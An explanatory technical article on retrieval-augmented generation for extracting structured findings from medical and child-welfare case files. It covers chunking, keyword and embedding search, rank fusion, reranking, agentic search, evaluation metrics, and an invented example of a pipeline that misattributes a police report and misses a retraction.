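# Retrieval-augmented generation for extracting findings from clinical and social-service records, and how it fails

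## Case files, findings and why a search step is added

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions from a collection of text using a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of writing to respond to text with text. A search program first selects the passages relevant to the question. The model then receives only those passages from the collection and writes an answer from them. Hospitals, researchers and public agencies now apply RAG to records about people. The collection is everything on file about one person, and the question might be whether a patient smokes, or whether a man who died had been living in his car. The answers go into a table with a row for each person and a column for each question, so that researchers can count facts that were previously recorded only in prose.

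### What a case file holds

A case file is all the documents that an organisation holds on one patient, client, family or incident. A hospital file consists mostly of notes, including the progress notes doctors write at each visit or on each day of a stay, nursing notes, records of telephone calls and discharge summaries. Child protection files are more mixed. *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives* (Lukmanjaya, Butler and colleagues, 2025) lists intake reports, psychologists' assessments, police and medical records, and the history of earlier contacts with the authorities. Caseworkers at the Canadian agency described in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) also record internal discussions, the services they deliver and their observations of the family.

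Oregon Courts' *Brody Jones Case*, a training packet for volunteers who review foster care cases, shows what a case file can look like. It is an invented file on a boy whom the state took from his parents at eleven months old, as it might stand six months later. It has 87 pages and 17 documents, including a custody report, two court orders, a nursing assessment and meeting notes. The documents are not in date order, and the court advises volunteers against reading the whole packet because that "would be overwhelming for anyone".

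Medical charts can be far longer. *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024) counted the notes available to emergency physicians in a Wisconsin health system at the start of 730,968 visits. The median patient arrived with 5 notes in 2006. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. Emergency patients are not typical, though. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) covered all 1.96 million patients with notes at Penn Medicine over six years and found a median record of only 4,285 words. The longest was 6.6 million words.

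Much of this text is copied. Steinkamp and colleagues counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes, and found that 50.1% of all words were duplicated. The true share is probably higher, because this method misses paraphrases. Copying also spreads mistakes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record* lists wrong entries of diabetes, cancer and, in one case, HIV infection among the errors that patients reported in their own notes. When such an entry is copied into later notes, it can look like several independent confirmations.

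Abbreviations are a more ordinary problem. "MI" can stand for myocardial infarction (a heart attack) or mitral insufficiency (a leaking heart valve) (Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*). Child welfare workers have their own abbreviations. In *Investigation Case Notes*, a mock file from the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF), "C/C" means a collateral contact, a conversation with someone outside the family.

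That mock file also puts three sisters, their mother and two fathers in one record, with the newest entry first. The evidence that the mother uses drugs is a remark the eldest girl made to a friend, which a school counsellor passed on to the caseworker. The mother herself mentions only medication for a back injury. In the Oregon packet, the words "foster care" refer to both the boy's own placement and his father's, some fifteen years earlier. *Using natural language processing to identify the status of homelessness* needed special exclusions for relatives who were homeless and for homelessness long past.

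Records also contain contradictions. The Oregon father tells the caseworker that he has never been arrested, but the same report summarises his arrest for drunk driving two months before. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) repeats an example from the scholar Dorothy Roberts in which one police officer described a home as in fair condition with food in it, and another described the same home as dirty with no food. Such conflicts are most likely at the start of a case, when, according to *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), caseworkers have little information and rely on impressions.

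Later entries may settle a conflict, but they rarely erase the earlier text, which still looks sound to anyone who reads it alone. Under the US health privacy rule, a hospital that accepts a patient's correction has to identify the affected records and append the amendment or link to it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Amendment of protected health information* (2020)), so the wrong sentence can stay where it was. Officials may first file the death certificate for an overdose as "pending investigation" or with a preliminary cause, according to the *Provisional County-Level Drug Overdose Death Counts* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Doctors also write down suspected diagnoses that they later rule out. *A rule-based electronic phenotyping algorithm for detecting clinically relevant cardiovascular disease cases* examined its program's 66 false alarms and found that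 43 were diagnoses that doctors had dismissed.

Some information never reaches the file, or reaches only a part that a computer cannot search. The Missouri Department of Social Services, in its *Child Welfare Manual* (2019), tells staff to keep papers on partner violence, including police records, witness statements and protection orders, in a paper section that nobody scans. Caseworkers in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* left out details during criminal investigations, for legal reasons. Chapman, Cordasco and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing longitudinal housing status using Electronic Health Record data* that staff can record a US veteran's housing only when the veteran comes in, and that visits for surgery or other procedures generally produce no note about it.

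### From prose to fields

Structured extraction means turning such a file into fields, each with a fixed list of permitted values. The CDC's reporting system for violent deaths has a field called "Homeless", with the values "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". CDC's *Public Health Considerations for Homelessness in Data Collection* reproduces the coding rules. "Yes" requires clear evidence in a document that the person was, for example, living in a car, a shelter or a tent. A person who moved to a motel after being evicted two weeks earlier is coded "No", as is a couple staying with a friend after being evicted. Many readers would call these people homeless, and a language model that follows everyday usage may well do the same.

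Coders may use "Unknown" only when the file gives the address as unknown and nothing else settles the question. They code every other case as "No", so a file with a home address and no mention of living conditions gets the same value as a file that documents a stable home. Other schemes separate the two with a value such as "not documented". A field also needs to specify a time period. The CDC suggests asking about the past two weeks for an outbreak of food poisoning, and about the past year or a whole lifetime for HIV. "Homeless in the past year: yes, no or not documented" is a usable field, while "homeless" alone leaves each coder to guess the period.

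People have automated this work for decades. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 263 methods for extracting clinical information, 65% of which relied on hand-written rules and dictionaries. Chapman and colleagues used a system of this type, which looks for phrases such as "sleeps in the park" or "lives in an apartment" and then for nearby words that change their meaning, such as "not currently". Its rules are easy to inspect, but only about two thirds of the housing statuses it assigned were right in its first setting, a rehousing programme for veterans.

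Trained classifiers came next. People label a large set of notes by hand, and a program learns the pattern from the labels. This copes better with varied wording, but almost every new field needs a new labelled set. *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) dates researchers' move to large language models to about 2023. These models can answer a question asked in plain words with few labelled examples or none.

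### Why search first

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The median 2022 chart in the Wisconsin study had 98,308 tokens, about 1.7 per word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, including instructions. When Patterson and colleagues wrote, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens, so the median chart fitted but a chart at the upper quartile, with 279,576, did not. Several models released since then accept about a million, enough for all but roughly the longest 4% of the Wisconsin charts. For the rest, anyone with access to such a model no longer has to add a search step just because the chart is long.

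Cost can still be a reason to add a search step. If a researcher wants fifty fields from that median chart and sends the whole chart with each question, the model has to process about 4.9 million tokens. If a search instead returns ten passages of 500 tokens for each question, the total is about 250,000. A single request with all fifty questions and one copy of the chart needs only about 100,000 tokens, but the model then has to answer fifty questions at once. On individual notes, Lopez and colleagues found that their search by medical terms sent the model an average of 1,100 tokens per note, compared with 6,100 when they sent everything.

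The other reason to search is that models can answer less accurately from long inputs than from short ones. Lopez and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence. Levy and colleagues lengthened the text around a set of reasoning questions and found that performance dropped well before the input reached the models' limits, regardless of where the key information appeared. Liu and colleagues found that models did worse when the key information was in the middle of the input than when it was at either end, an effect they named "lost in the middle". Both experiments used models, including GPT-3.5, that are several generations older than those of late 2026, so they are good evidence that the weakness has existed but not of how large it is now.

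Most of a file is also irrelevant to any one field. *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* reports that four automated methods between them flagged 1,411 of 25,217 notes on 795 patients, or 5.6%, as related to housing. Leaving out the rest seems likely to help only if the search returns the right 5.6%, because the model cannot use a note it never receives.

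### Two things called RAG

Patrick Lewis and colleagues coined the term RAG in 2020 for a system that fetched Wikipedia passages to help a model answer general questions. Much medical writing also uses the term for retrieving outside knowledge. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviews 70 studies and defines RAG as giving a model access to external knowledge sources, such as medical literature and clinical guidelines. Chen and colleagues, who write specifically about extraction, use the term for retrieving guideline excerpts, standard terminologies and a hospital's own word lists. This is reference retrieval, in which the model gets the note and outside material that helps to interpret it.

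Lopez and colleagues also use "RAG" for a search of the patient's own notes, which is record retrieval. If reference retrieval fetches the wrong guideline, the model still has the whole note, but if record retrieval misses the one note that mentions a shelter, the model never receives that evidence and may return "no" for someone who had slept there for months. A good result for one kind of retrieval is therefore weak support for the other, and a study's title or abstract often doesn't make clear which kind it tested. Even the review by Amugongo and colleagues includes a record search among its 70 studies, in which Thompson and colleagues pulled snippets from patients' own charts to identify pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs).

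### Why agencies run models locally

Using the strongest models means sending files to their developers' servers, which many agencies will not do, particularly with child protection records. Lukmanjaya and colleagues call these data some of the most difficult for researchers to access, because a leak could expose children to further harm. They recommend removing names and addresses, downloading a model from a verified source, and running it offline in a closed virtual machine so that even hidden malicious code could not send anything out. Chen and colleagues also list running the model on the institution's premises as one of their privacy controls.

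An agency that runs models on its own computers can use only those that developers let others download and that its hardware can hold. Patterson and colleagues noted in 2024 that most open models had smaller token limits than GPT-4 Turbo. Such an agency needs a search step more than a laboratory with a million-token window does.

### Measuring how well it works

Researchers usually judge an extraction system by comparing its findings with those of people who have read the same files. For example, human readers might identify a certain finding in 20 of 100 files, while the system flags 25 files, 15 of them correctly.

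| | Finding in file | Finding not in file |
|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 15 | 10 |
| System does not | 5 | 70 |

Precision is the share of reported findings that are right, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of true findings that the system reports, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy is a poor guide here because the system is right on 85 of 100 files, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 80.

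Thompson and colleagues' record search reached an F1 of 0.75, against 0.62 for a decision rule devised by expert physicians, but F1 alone does not show whether the gain came from fewer false alarms or fewer missed patients. The distinction matters in child welfare, where a false alarm puts a false statement on a family's record and a missed finding overlooks a child's situation.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Here the two coders are the system and the human readers, who agree on 85% of files. The system marks 25% of files as yes and the humans mark 20%, so by chance both would mark yes on 5% of files and no on 60%, agreeing on 65% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0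 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Researchers also compute kappa between two humans to check how reliable the human labels are. Lopez and colleagues' annotators reached 0.93 on chest X-ray findings and 0.86 on a set of fields that included depression, substance use and homelessness. For the veterans' housing system, expert annotators reached 0.7. When specialists reading the same note disagree that often about whether a person is stably housed, a second specialist would have agreed with some of the system's answers that a study counts as mistakes.

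## How a pipeline turns a case file into a table of findings

In an invented example, a child welfare agency has a 120,000-token file on a family. On 31 December, the agency wants to use it to fill in one field, which records whether the mother has experienced violence from a partner in the past 12 months. The field can be "yes", "no" or "not documented", and three entries in the file are relevant.

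| Date | Document | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Home visit note | "Mother reports that her partner pushed her against the kitchen door on Saturday. She is afraid of him." |
| 9 July | Home visit note | "She says what she told us in the spring did not happen. She was angry with him about money." |
| 18 November | Police report | "Officers attended an assault. The victim states that her partner hit her in the face." |

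The victim in the police report is the mother's sister. Her name appears only on the cover sheet, and the report is in the file because the children were staying with her that night.

The July entry does not settle what happened in March, since people also withdraw true reports, sometimes out of fear. A careful reader would record that the mother reported violence and later withdrew the report, and would disregard the assault on the aunt. Whether a pipeline produces the same record depends on many small design choices. Several groups of hospital researchers have described their pipelines in enough detail to trace how each step would handle the family's file.

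### Cleaning, cutting and labelling the text

Software first has to turn the file into plain text, using optical character recognition (OCR) to convert images of scanned pages into characters. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at University Medicine Essen, a German hospital, that excludes documents when their OCR text is too poor. In a random sample of 10,000 patients, this filter excluded a median of 10.3% of a patient's documents, and 52% for the worst-affected patient. Someone who reads only the final table can't tell which documents were excluded.

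The Essen system also removes duplicate documents, a median of 33.5% per patient. Duplicates do more harm in a search than in ordinary reading, because five copies of one sentence can fill a top-5 result. *CLI-RAG* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025), whose pipeline writes progress notes rather than filling in fields, removes copies after the search by dropping chunks with nearly identical embeddings. This also catches paraphrases, but a loose similarity threshold could drop a note that differs from an earlier one only by the word "not".

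Other cleaning is more routine. Keerthana and Gupta remove leftover code from the record system's screens, standardise headings and bullets, and join numbers to their labels, so that a white blood cell count reads "WBC: 17.5". AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, remove template text and put all dates into one format. The family's file is 120,000 tokens long after cleaning, and the OCR has read the police report correctly.

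The program then cuts the text into chunks. The simplest way is to cut at a fixed length, which turns the family's file into 300 chunks of 400 tokens. A cut can fall in the middle of a thought, so many pipelines overlap neighbouring chunks. With an overlap of 50 tokens, the same file would give 343 chunks.

A more careful method follows the document's own structure. Keerthana and Gupta split each note at its section headings, then divide long sections into overlapping pieces. They put text under no recognised heading into a section called "Unlabeled" so that it stays searchable. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues work with German records of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. They merge sections shorter than 50 words into a neighbour and split those longer than 350. The Essen system cuts everything twice, into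 large chunks for searching and small passages for citing. *Extracting Breast Cancer Phenotypes from Clinical Notes* (2026) describes a pipeline that leaves a note whole unless it exceeds 2,500 tokens.

The police report in the family's file is split into three chunks. One contains the cover sheet with the aunt's name, and the next contains the officers' account, which refers only to "the victim". A 50-token overlap would repeat the name in the next chunk only if it appeared at the very end of the cover sheet.

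Each chunk also needs labels, known as metadata, because its text alone may not show when it was written or in what kind of document. Keerthana and Gupta store the patient, the hospital admission, the visit date, the note type, the section and the chunk's position within the section. Moll and colleagues map their report types to nine standard categories, so that a search can return only pathology reports from one year.

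Such filters work only as well as their labels, which were poor in the Essen data. Only 1.9% of documents had a recorded author, and many of the more than 1,000 document categories differed only in wording. The date in the metadata matched the date in the text for at most 58.8% of documents, and for 36.5% the two were more than a day apart. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues first built a pipeline that filtered by date, category and hospital stay, but abandoned it because each filter relied on labels that were missing or wrong. These figures come from one hospital, but it has nearly 2 billion stored data items and a national standard for recording them, so a small agency probably can't count on better labels.

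The family's pipeline therefore prints the date and document type beside each chunk but does not filter on them. It does not label which person a chunk is about. The police report has the same family case number as everything else in the file, so its label does not show whether a chunk is about the aunt or the mother.

### Indexing and writing the query

An index lets a program find chunks without rereading the whole file for every question. Pipelines commonly build two indexes. A keyword index lists, for each word, the chunks that contain it. Moll and colleagues reduce the words in their index to stems, so that "pushes" matches "pushed". An embedding index stores an embedding for each chunk. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a separate model computes from the text. Lopez and colleagues tested a variant that searches by medical terms instead.

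The next step is to turn the field into a search query. "Partner violence in the past 12 months" is a poor query because caseworkers tend to write down what happened, not its category. One of Moll and colleagues' comparison pipelines has the language model rewrite each question as up to eight narrower queries. Keerthana and Gupta write their queries by hand and search in two stages. They first search all note types with general questions, such as "What symptoms did the patient report?", to find which types hold useful material. They then search each of those types separately with more specific questions.

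The agency's query for the family is "partner violence hit pushed afraid assault". These words are sensible for finding a report of violence, but they don't help find a retraction of that report, and the agency didn't think to add phrases such as "did not happen" or "made it up".

### Searching by word and by meaning

The usual formula for keyword search is BM25. For a query Q and a chunk d, it adds up a score for every word q in the query:

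$$S(Q,d)=\sum_{q \in Q} \mathrm{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(1-b+b\cdot\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, |d| is the chunk's length and avgdl is the average length of all chunks. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. A common version is

$$\mathrm{IDF}(q)=\ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

where N is the number of chunks and n the number that contain the word. If "mother" occurs in 150 of the family's 300 chunks, its weight is ln(150.5 ÷ 150.5), which is zero, so adding it to the query would change nothing. "Assault" occurs in only 3 chunks and has a weight of 4.4.

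The designer chooses the settings k₁ and b. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops adding to a chunk's score. Moll and colleagues set it to 1.2 in one pipeline. At that value, a word in a chunk of average length adds its IDF weight once if it occurs once, 1.4 times if it occurs twice, and never more than 2.2 times. The constant b, which they set to 0.75, controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long chunks, which contain more words of every kind. It has no effect on the family's file because all the chunks are the same length.

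Suppose that "partner" occurs in 40 chunks, "afraid" in 6, "hit" in 5 and "pushed" in 4. The scores are then:

| Chunk | Matching words and weights | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| Police report, 18 November | partner 1.9, hit 4.0, assault 4.4 | 10.3 |
| Leaflet for a women's support service | partner 1.9, afraid 3.8, assault 4.4 | 10.1 |
| Home visit, 12 March | partner 1.9, pushed 4.2, afraid 3.8 | 9.9 |
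| Home visit, 9 July | none | 0 |

The July chunk scores zero because it refers to the mother's partner only as "him" and to what she said in March only as "what she told us".

Embedding search should do better on this kind of problem, since it does not need matching words. It compares the query's embedding E(Q) with each chunk's embedding E(d) by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(Q,d)=\frac{E(Q)\cdot E(d)}{\|E(Q)\|\,\|E(d)\|}$$

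The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, and dividing by it means that only their directions affect the result. If embeddings had two numbers, a query at (4, 3) and a chunk at (3, 4) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96, while the same query and a chunk at (−3, 4) would have a similarity of 0.

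But one embedding has to represent the whole chunk. The July visit was mostly about school uniforms and a broken boiler, and two sentences of the 400-token chunk are about the withdrawal. The chunk's embedding is therefore close to those of other notes about household matters, and the chunk ranks 41st out of 300.

Very short chunks cause the opposite trouble. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues point out that embedding search tends to favour short fragments with little information in them, such as a stray table heading. They multiply each similarity by a penalty that depends on the chunk's length ℓ in characters:

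$$p(\ell)=\tfrac{2}{3}\min\left(\tfrac{\ell}{40},1\right)+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

A fragment of 10 characters keeps half its score, and anything of 40 characters or more keeps all of it.

### Combining and reranking the results

The pipeline now has two rankings to combine. Adding the scores directly would not work well, because BM25 scores here run to 10 and cosine similarity never exceeds 1, so the keyword search would nearly always win. Some designers rescale both scores and blend them. Others ignore the scores and use only the ranks, which is the idea behind reciprocal rank fusion:

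$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{s}\frac{1}{k+\mathrm{rank}_s(d)}$$

The sum runs over the searches s, rank_s(d) is chunk d's position in the results of search s, and k is a constant, usually 60.

The police chunk comes 1st in the keyword search and 7th in the embedding search, so its fused score is 1/61 + 1/67 = 0.0313. The March chunk comes 3rd in both, so it scores 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 and ranks slightly higher. Without the constant of 60 added to each rank, the police chunk would have scored much higher, with 1 + 1/7 = 1.14 against 2/3 = 0.67. The constant flattens the differences near the top of each list, so two good ranks count for more than one excellent rank and one middling one.

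The formula and the number 60 come from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*. They picked 60 after a pilot experiment that combined 30 rankings and tried constants from 0 to 500. Mean average precision, a measure of how near the top the relevant documents come, was 0.2072 with a constant of 0, 0.2145 with 60 and 0.2098 with 500. The exact value hardly mattered, at least for 30 rankings of general test collections. The experiment is weak evidence about fusing two rankings of one family's file, which is a rather different task.

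Pipelines fuse only the top of each ranking. AlMannaa and colleagues take twice as many chunks from each search as they finally need, so for a top-5 they take the best ten from each. The leaflet is 2nd by keywords but outside the embedding search's first ten, so it gets only 1/62, or 0.0161. The July chunk is in neither list, so it gets nothing and drops out here. In a pipeline that searches only once, no later step can bring it back. This is usually called a retrieval miss, meaning that the passage is in the file but the search does not return it.

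Fusion leaves ten candidates, and a slower, more exact method then reranks them. The method AlMannaa and colleagues use is called late interaction. Instead of one embedding per chunk, it computes one for every token, and scores a chunk like this:

$$S_{\mathrm{MaxSim}}(Q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\;\max_{1\le r\le |d|}\langle \mathbf{q}_i,\mathbf{d}_r\rangle$$

Here **q**ᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token in the query, **d**ᵣ is that of the r-th token in the chunk, |Q| and |d| are the numbers of tokens, and the angle brackets stand for the same multiply-and-add as in the cosine formula. For each query token, the program finds the most similar token in the chunk, then adds up the similarity scores. For the query words "partner" and "violence" alone, the March chunk scores 1.55 if its best matches are "partner" at 0.95 and "pushed" at 0.60. The police chunk scores 1.75 if its best matches are "partner"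 at 0.95 and "assault" at 0.80, so it moves ahead of the March chunk.

Moll and colleagues instead rerank with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and one chunk together and returns a single relevance score. Running either method on all 300 chunks would take much more computing than a first search, so pipelines apply it only to the shortlist. Neither can use the aunt's name, because it is in a chunk that is not being scored.

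The reranker keeps five chunks: the police account, the March note, the leaflet, a nursery note about who collects the children, and a risk assessment from three years ago. Together they contain 2,000 tokens, or 1.7% of the file.

### Asking for the answer

The order of the five chunks in the prompt is another choice. AlMannaa and colleagues sort them by date rather than by score, so that the model receives a timeline. Keerthana and Gupta sort by note type, section and position, and put a label in square brackets before each chunk to show its source. In the family's case, the agency sorts by date, which puts the March note just before the November police account and makes the two look like one man's violence getting worse.

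The prompt contains the sorted chunks, the field's definition and a schema, which fixes the answer's form and permitted values. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, written for hospital discharge summaries. The model must return only a single object in JSON, a standard machine-readable data format. It may extract only what the note states or strongly implies, and when uncertain it should "prefer 'not_documented' over guessing". Moll and colleagues' prompt also distinguishes "not documented" from "no".

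Some pipelines add reference material to the prompt. In *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, Karim and Uzuner (2026) extracted observations from transcripts of nurses talking with patients. They searched a set of already labelled transcripts for similar examples and put these in the prompt. Reference retrieval like this might help a model decide whether a push counts as violence, but it would not supply the July note.

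Pipelines can also enforce the schema in software. Chen and colleagues describe function calling, in which the developer specifies the fields and their types in advance and the model has to fill them in. For the family, the model returns:

```
{
  "partner_violence_12_months": "yes",
  "evidence": [
    {"source": "Home visit, 12 March",
     "quote": "her partner pushed her against the kitchen door"},
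    {"source": "Police report, 18 November",
     "quote": "her partner hit her in the face"}
  ]
}
```

This answer looks good. It quotes two sources word for word, from two organisations, eight months apart and both within the 12-month period. The instruction to prefer "not documented" has no effect because nothing in the five chunks gives a reason for doubt. Given only this prompt, "yes" is a reasonable answer.

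But one of the two sources is about another woman, and the mother has withdrawn what she said in the other. The police quotation is an example of missing context, where the pipeline retrieves a passage without the text needed to understand it. "Yes" may still be correct, if the mother withdrew a true report, but the evidence given for it is much weaker than it appears.

### Checking the answer and merging the notes

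Most automatic checks concern the answer's format. The breast cancer pipeline checks that the answer is valid JSON and fits the schema, and returns it to the model until it passes. Another program then standardises dates, tumour sizes and yes-or-no values. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset made from the discharge summaries of a US hospital, adds checks on content. Its pipeline converts all temperatures to Fahrenheit and flags physiologically unlikely values for a researcher, but keeps the original wording. Karim and Uzuner send the answer through a model a second time as an audit, which brought modest gains by correcting departures from the schema.

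Citations allow a stronger check. Moll and colleagues' program compares every citation in an answer with the list of passages the model received and flags any that are not on it. A program can also test whether each quotation occurs in the file. These checks catch invented evidence, and the family's answer passes both.

The remaining safeguard is human review. At Essen a clinician accepts or rejects every value after looking at the cited passages. Chen and colleagues suggest sending only some cases for human review, for example when a check fails or the model reports low confidence, and storing corrections alongside the original evidence. The family's answer would trigger neither condition. A reviewer who received it would see two quotations that fit the value, and would find the problem only by reading the police report's cover sheet or by reading on past March.

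A file usually contains several notes relevant to the same field, and the pipeline has to reduce them to one value. If all the chunks go into one prompt, as they did for the family, the model merges the information itself. Other pipelines extract a value from each note separately and then apply a rule, which is easier to inspect. For a yes-or-no field, an obvious rule is to answer "yes" if any note gives a "yes". Another rule is to use the value from the most recent note. Moll and colleagues gave that instruction to the doctors who wrote their reference answers, and built the same rule into one of their systems. A program can also leave conflicts unresolved and send them to a person.

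| Merging rule | March and November only, with the victim taken for the mother | All three entries, with the aunt recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Any "yes" counts | yes | yes |
| Most recent note wins | yes | no |
| Conflicts go to a person | yes | conflict |

The choice of rule matters a good deal once July is included, although every rule gives "yes" for the two entries that the search returned. "Most recent note wins" is sensible for deciding whether a patient is taking a medicine today, but it suits a field covering 12 months much less well. A woman whose partner hit her in March and who is safe in July has still experienced violence within the year.

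Finally, the pipeline writes the merged value into the family's row of the table. Fields with several values per person, such as medicines, need a separate table with one row per value. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* has 16 tables for this sort of reason, some with one row per hospital admission and others with many.

### Passing on the parent note

Most variants of this basic procedure are meant to give the model more than a few isolated chunks. In one, which AlMannaa and colleagues call hierarchical retrieval, the pipeline finds the best small chunks as before, then puts the full notes they came from into the prompt in date order, including each note only once. The small chunks make the search precise, and the full notes restore the surrounding text.

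Passing the model whole notes instead of chunks makes the prompt longer. If the family's five notes average 1,200 tokens, the prompt grows from 2,000 tokens to 6,000, or 5% of the file. AlMannaa and colleagues gave the model the parents of three, five or seven chunks, but five, ten or fifteen chunks when they used chunks alone.

In the family's case, retrieving each chunk's parent fixes the error with the police report, because the model now receives the cover sheet with the aunt's name and can leave the assault out. The July visit is in a separate note, and none of that note's chunks were in the top five, so the model still doesn't receive it. The answer is still "yes", but with one source instead of two.

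### Repeating the search until the evidence seems sufficient

A second variant searches more than once. In the version Moll and colleagues call iterative RAG, a model splits the question into narrower queries. The pipeline runs keyword and embedding searches for each query, combines and reranks the results, and passes them to the model, which checks whether they are enough to answer the question. If not, the model writes more queries to find what is missing, and the loop continues for several rounds.

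The model can judge whether it has enough evidence only from the passages it has already retrieved. After the first round for the family, it has a March report and a November report that seem to agree, so the loop stops with the same wrong evidence as before. If the first search had returned only the March note, the model might well have searched for confirmation and found the July record. A designer can reduce this risk by requiring one query in every case, such as "did the person later deny, correct or withdraw this?"

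### Agentic search

In agentic search, the model has a set of tools and decides what to do at each step. Moll and colleagues' system runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that fits on one graphics processor, and works in four phases.

First, the model analyses the question, lists the information it needs and picks instruction modules from a library of 41. These modules, which the researchers call skills, cover tasks such as reconstructing a course of treatment or resolving contradictory notes. The model picks 6.7 skills on average, which keeps the instructions to about 8,000 tokens instead of 49,000.

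It then writes a plan, which is an ordered list of steps. Each step has a tool to use, the evidence required and a condition for stopping. The plan must be in a valid format, and the system allows three attempts.

In the third phase the model carries out the plan in at most eight rounds. In each round it can call a tool, move on to the next step or finish. The tools include a keyword search of reports that can filter by type and date, a lookup of laboratory values and calculators for standard medical scores. Between rounds the system keeps the question, the evidence so far, what is still missing and the stopping conditions. It blocks repeated queries. If a search returns nothing, the system asks for twice as many results next time, then shortens the query to its keywords, then drops any date limits. It stops searching when the collected text reaches 120,000 tokens.

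If the question calls for it, a rule-based program ranks the evidence by date and authority, then selects a value, abstains, or reports a conflict. Finally, the model writes its answer in a fixed format with citations.

The Essen system is similar but has no fixed plan, and it runs on the open model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. Its agent can search by meaning, open a document, query structured data such as laboratory results, or list the patient's documents with a short preview of each. The program builds each preview from the passages that best match the question, in the order they appear in the document, until it has at least 200 words. Such systems can be fragile. When the researchers gave the agent patient metadata in JSON, certain patients' records reliably made it issue malformed commands. Switching to Markdown, a simpler text format, ended the failures.

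On the family's file, an agent of this kind could find the July note in ways that a single search could not. It could list every document dated after 12 March, see a home visit in July and open it, even if no word in the note matched the query. It could also open the police report at the first page. Having found both, it could return "conflict" and cite the March and July visits. Within the 120,000-token limit, it could even read nearly the whole file.

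The pipeline might not search again. Moll and colleagues' program widens a search only when it returns nothing, and the first search of the family's file returns five chunks, two of which appear decisive. If the plan's stopping condition is "a dated report of violence within 12 months", the March note meets it in the first round.

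## Where errors enter and how they add up

### Four kinds of failure

Errors can enter a table cell at almost any step between the scanned page and the finished row. Sorting them by how far the evidence got helps determine what to repair. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes three failures: the search returns nothing from the right source, the prompt lacks the passage with the answer, or the model has the passage and still answers wrongly. A better index may help when the search misses the right source, but not when the model misreads the passage. Case files need slightly different categories.

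| Failure | What happened to the evidence | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval miss | The passage is in the file but never reaches the prompt | Cleaning, chunking, query writing, search, reranking |
| Missing context | The passage reaches the prompt without the text that fixes its meaning, such as its date, its subject or a later correction | Chunking, labelling, search |
| Misreading | The passage and its context reach the model, which draws the wrong value from them | Answering, merging |
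| Unsupported finding | Nothing in the file supports the value | Answering |

A document that an OCR filter excludes before indexing also causes a retrieval miss, since no search can return it.

Retrieval often misses context when a rule and its exceptions are on different pages. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested models on long credit card agreements. The models were slightly less accurate with eight 900-token chunks per question than with the whole agreement, mainly because the chunks left out conditions that the calculation needed.

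Misreading is easiest to observe in studies with no search step, where retrieval can't be at fault. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, a model produced 21 false alarms and 2 misses at one health system. Three of the false alarms came from notes that recommended a future placement, which the model took to mean the patient already lived in a facility. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* reports similar errors in discharge summaries, including mistaking past drug use for current use and another person for the patient.

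If the search misses a passage and the model then guesses, the error can be classified as either a failed search or a guess that the prompt doesn't support. The simplest rule is to check whether the passage is in the file, then whether it is in the prompt, and to classify the error by the earliest failure.

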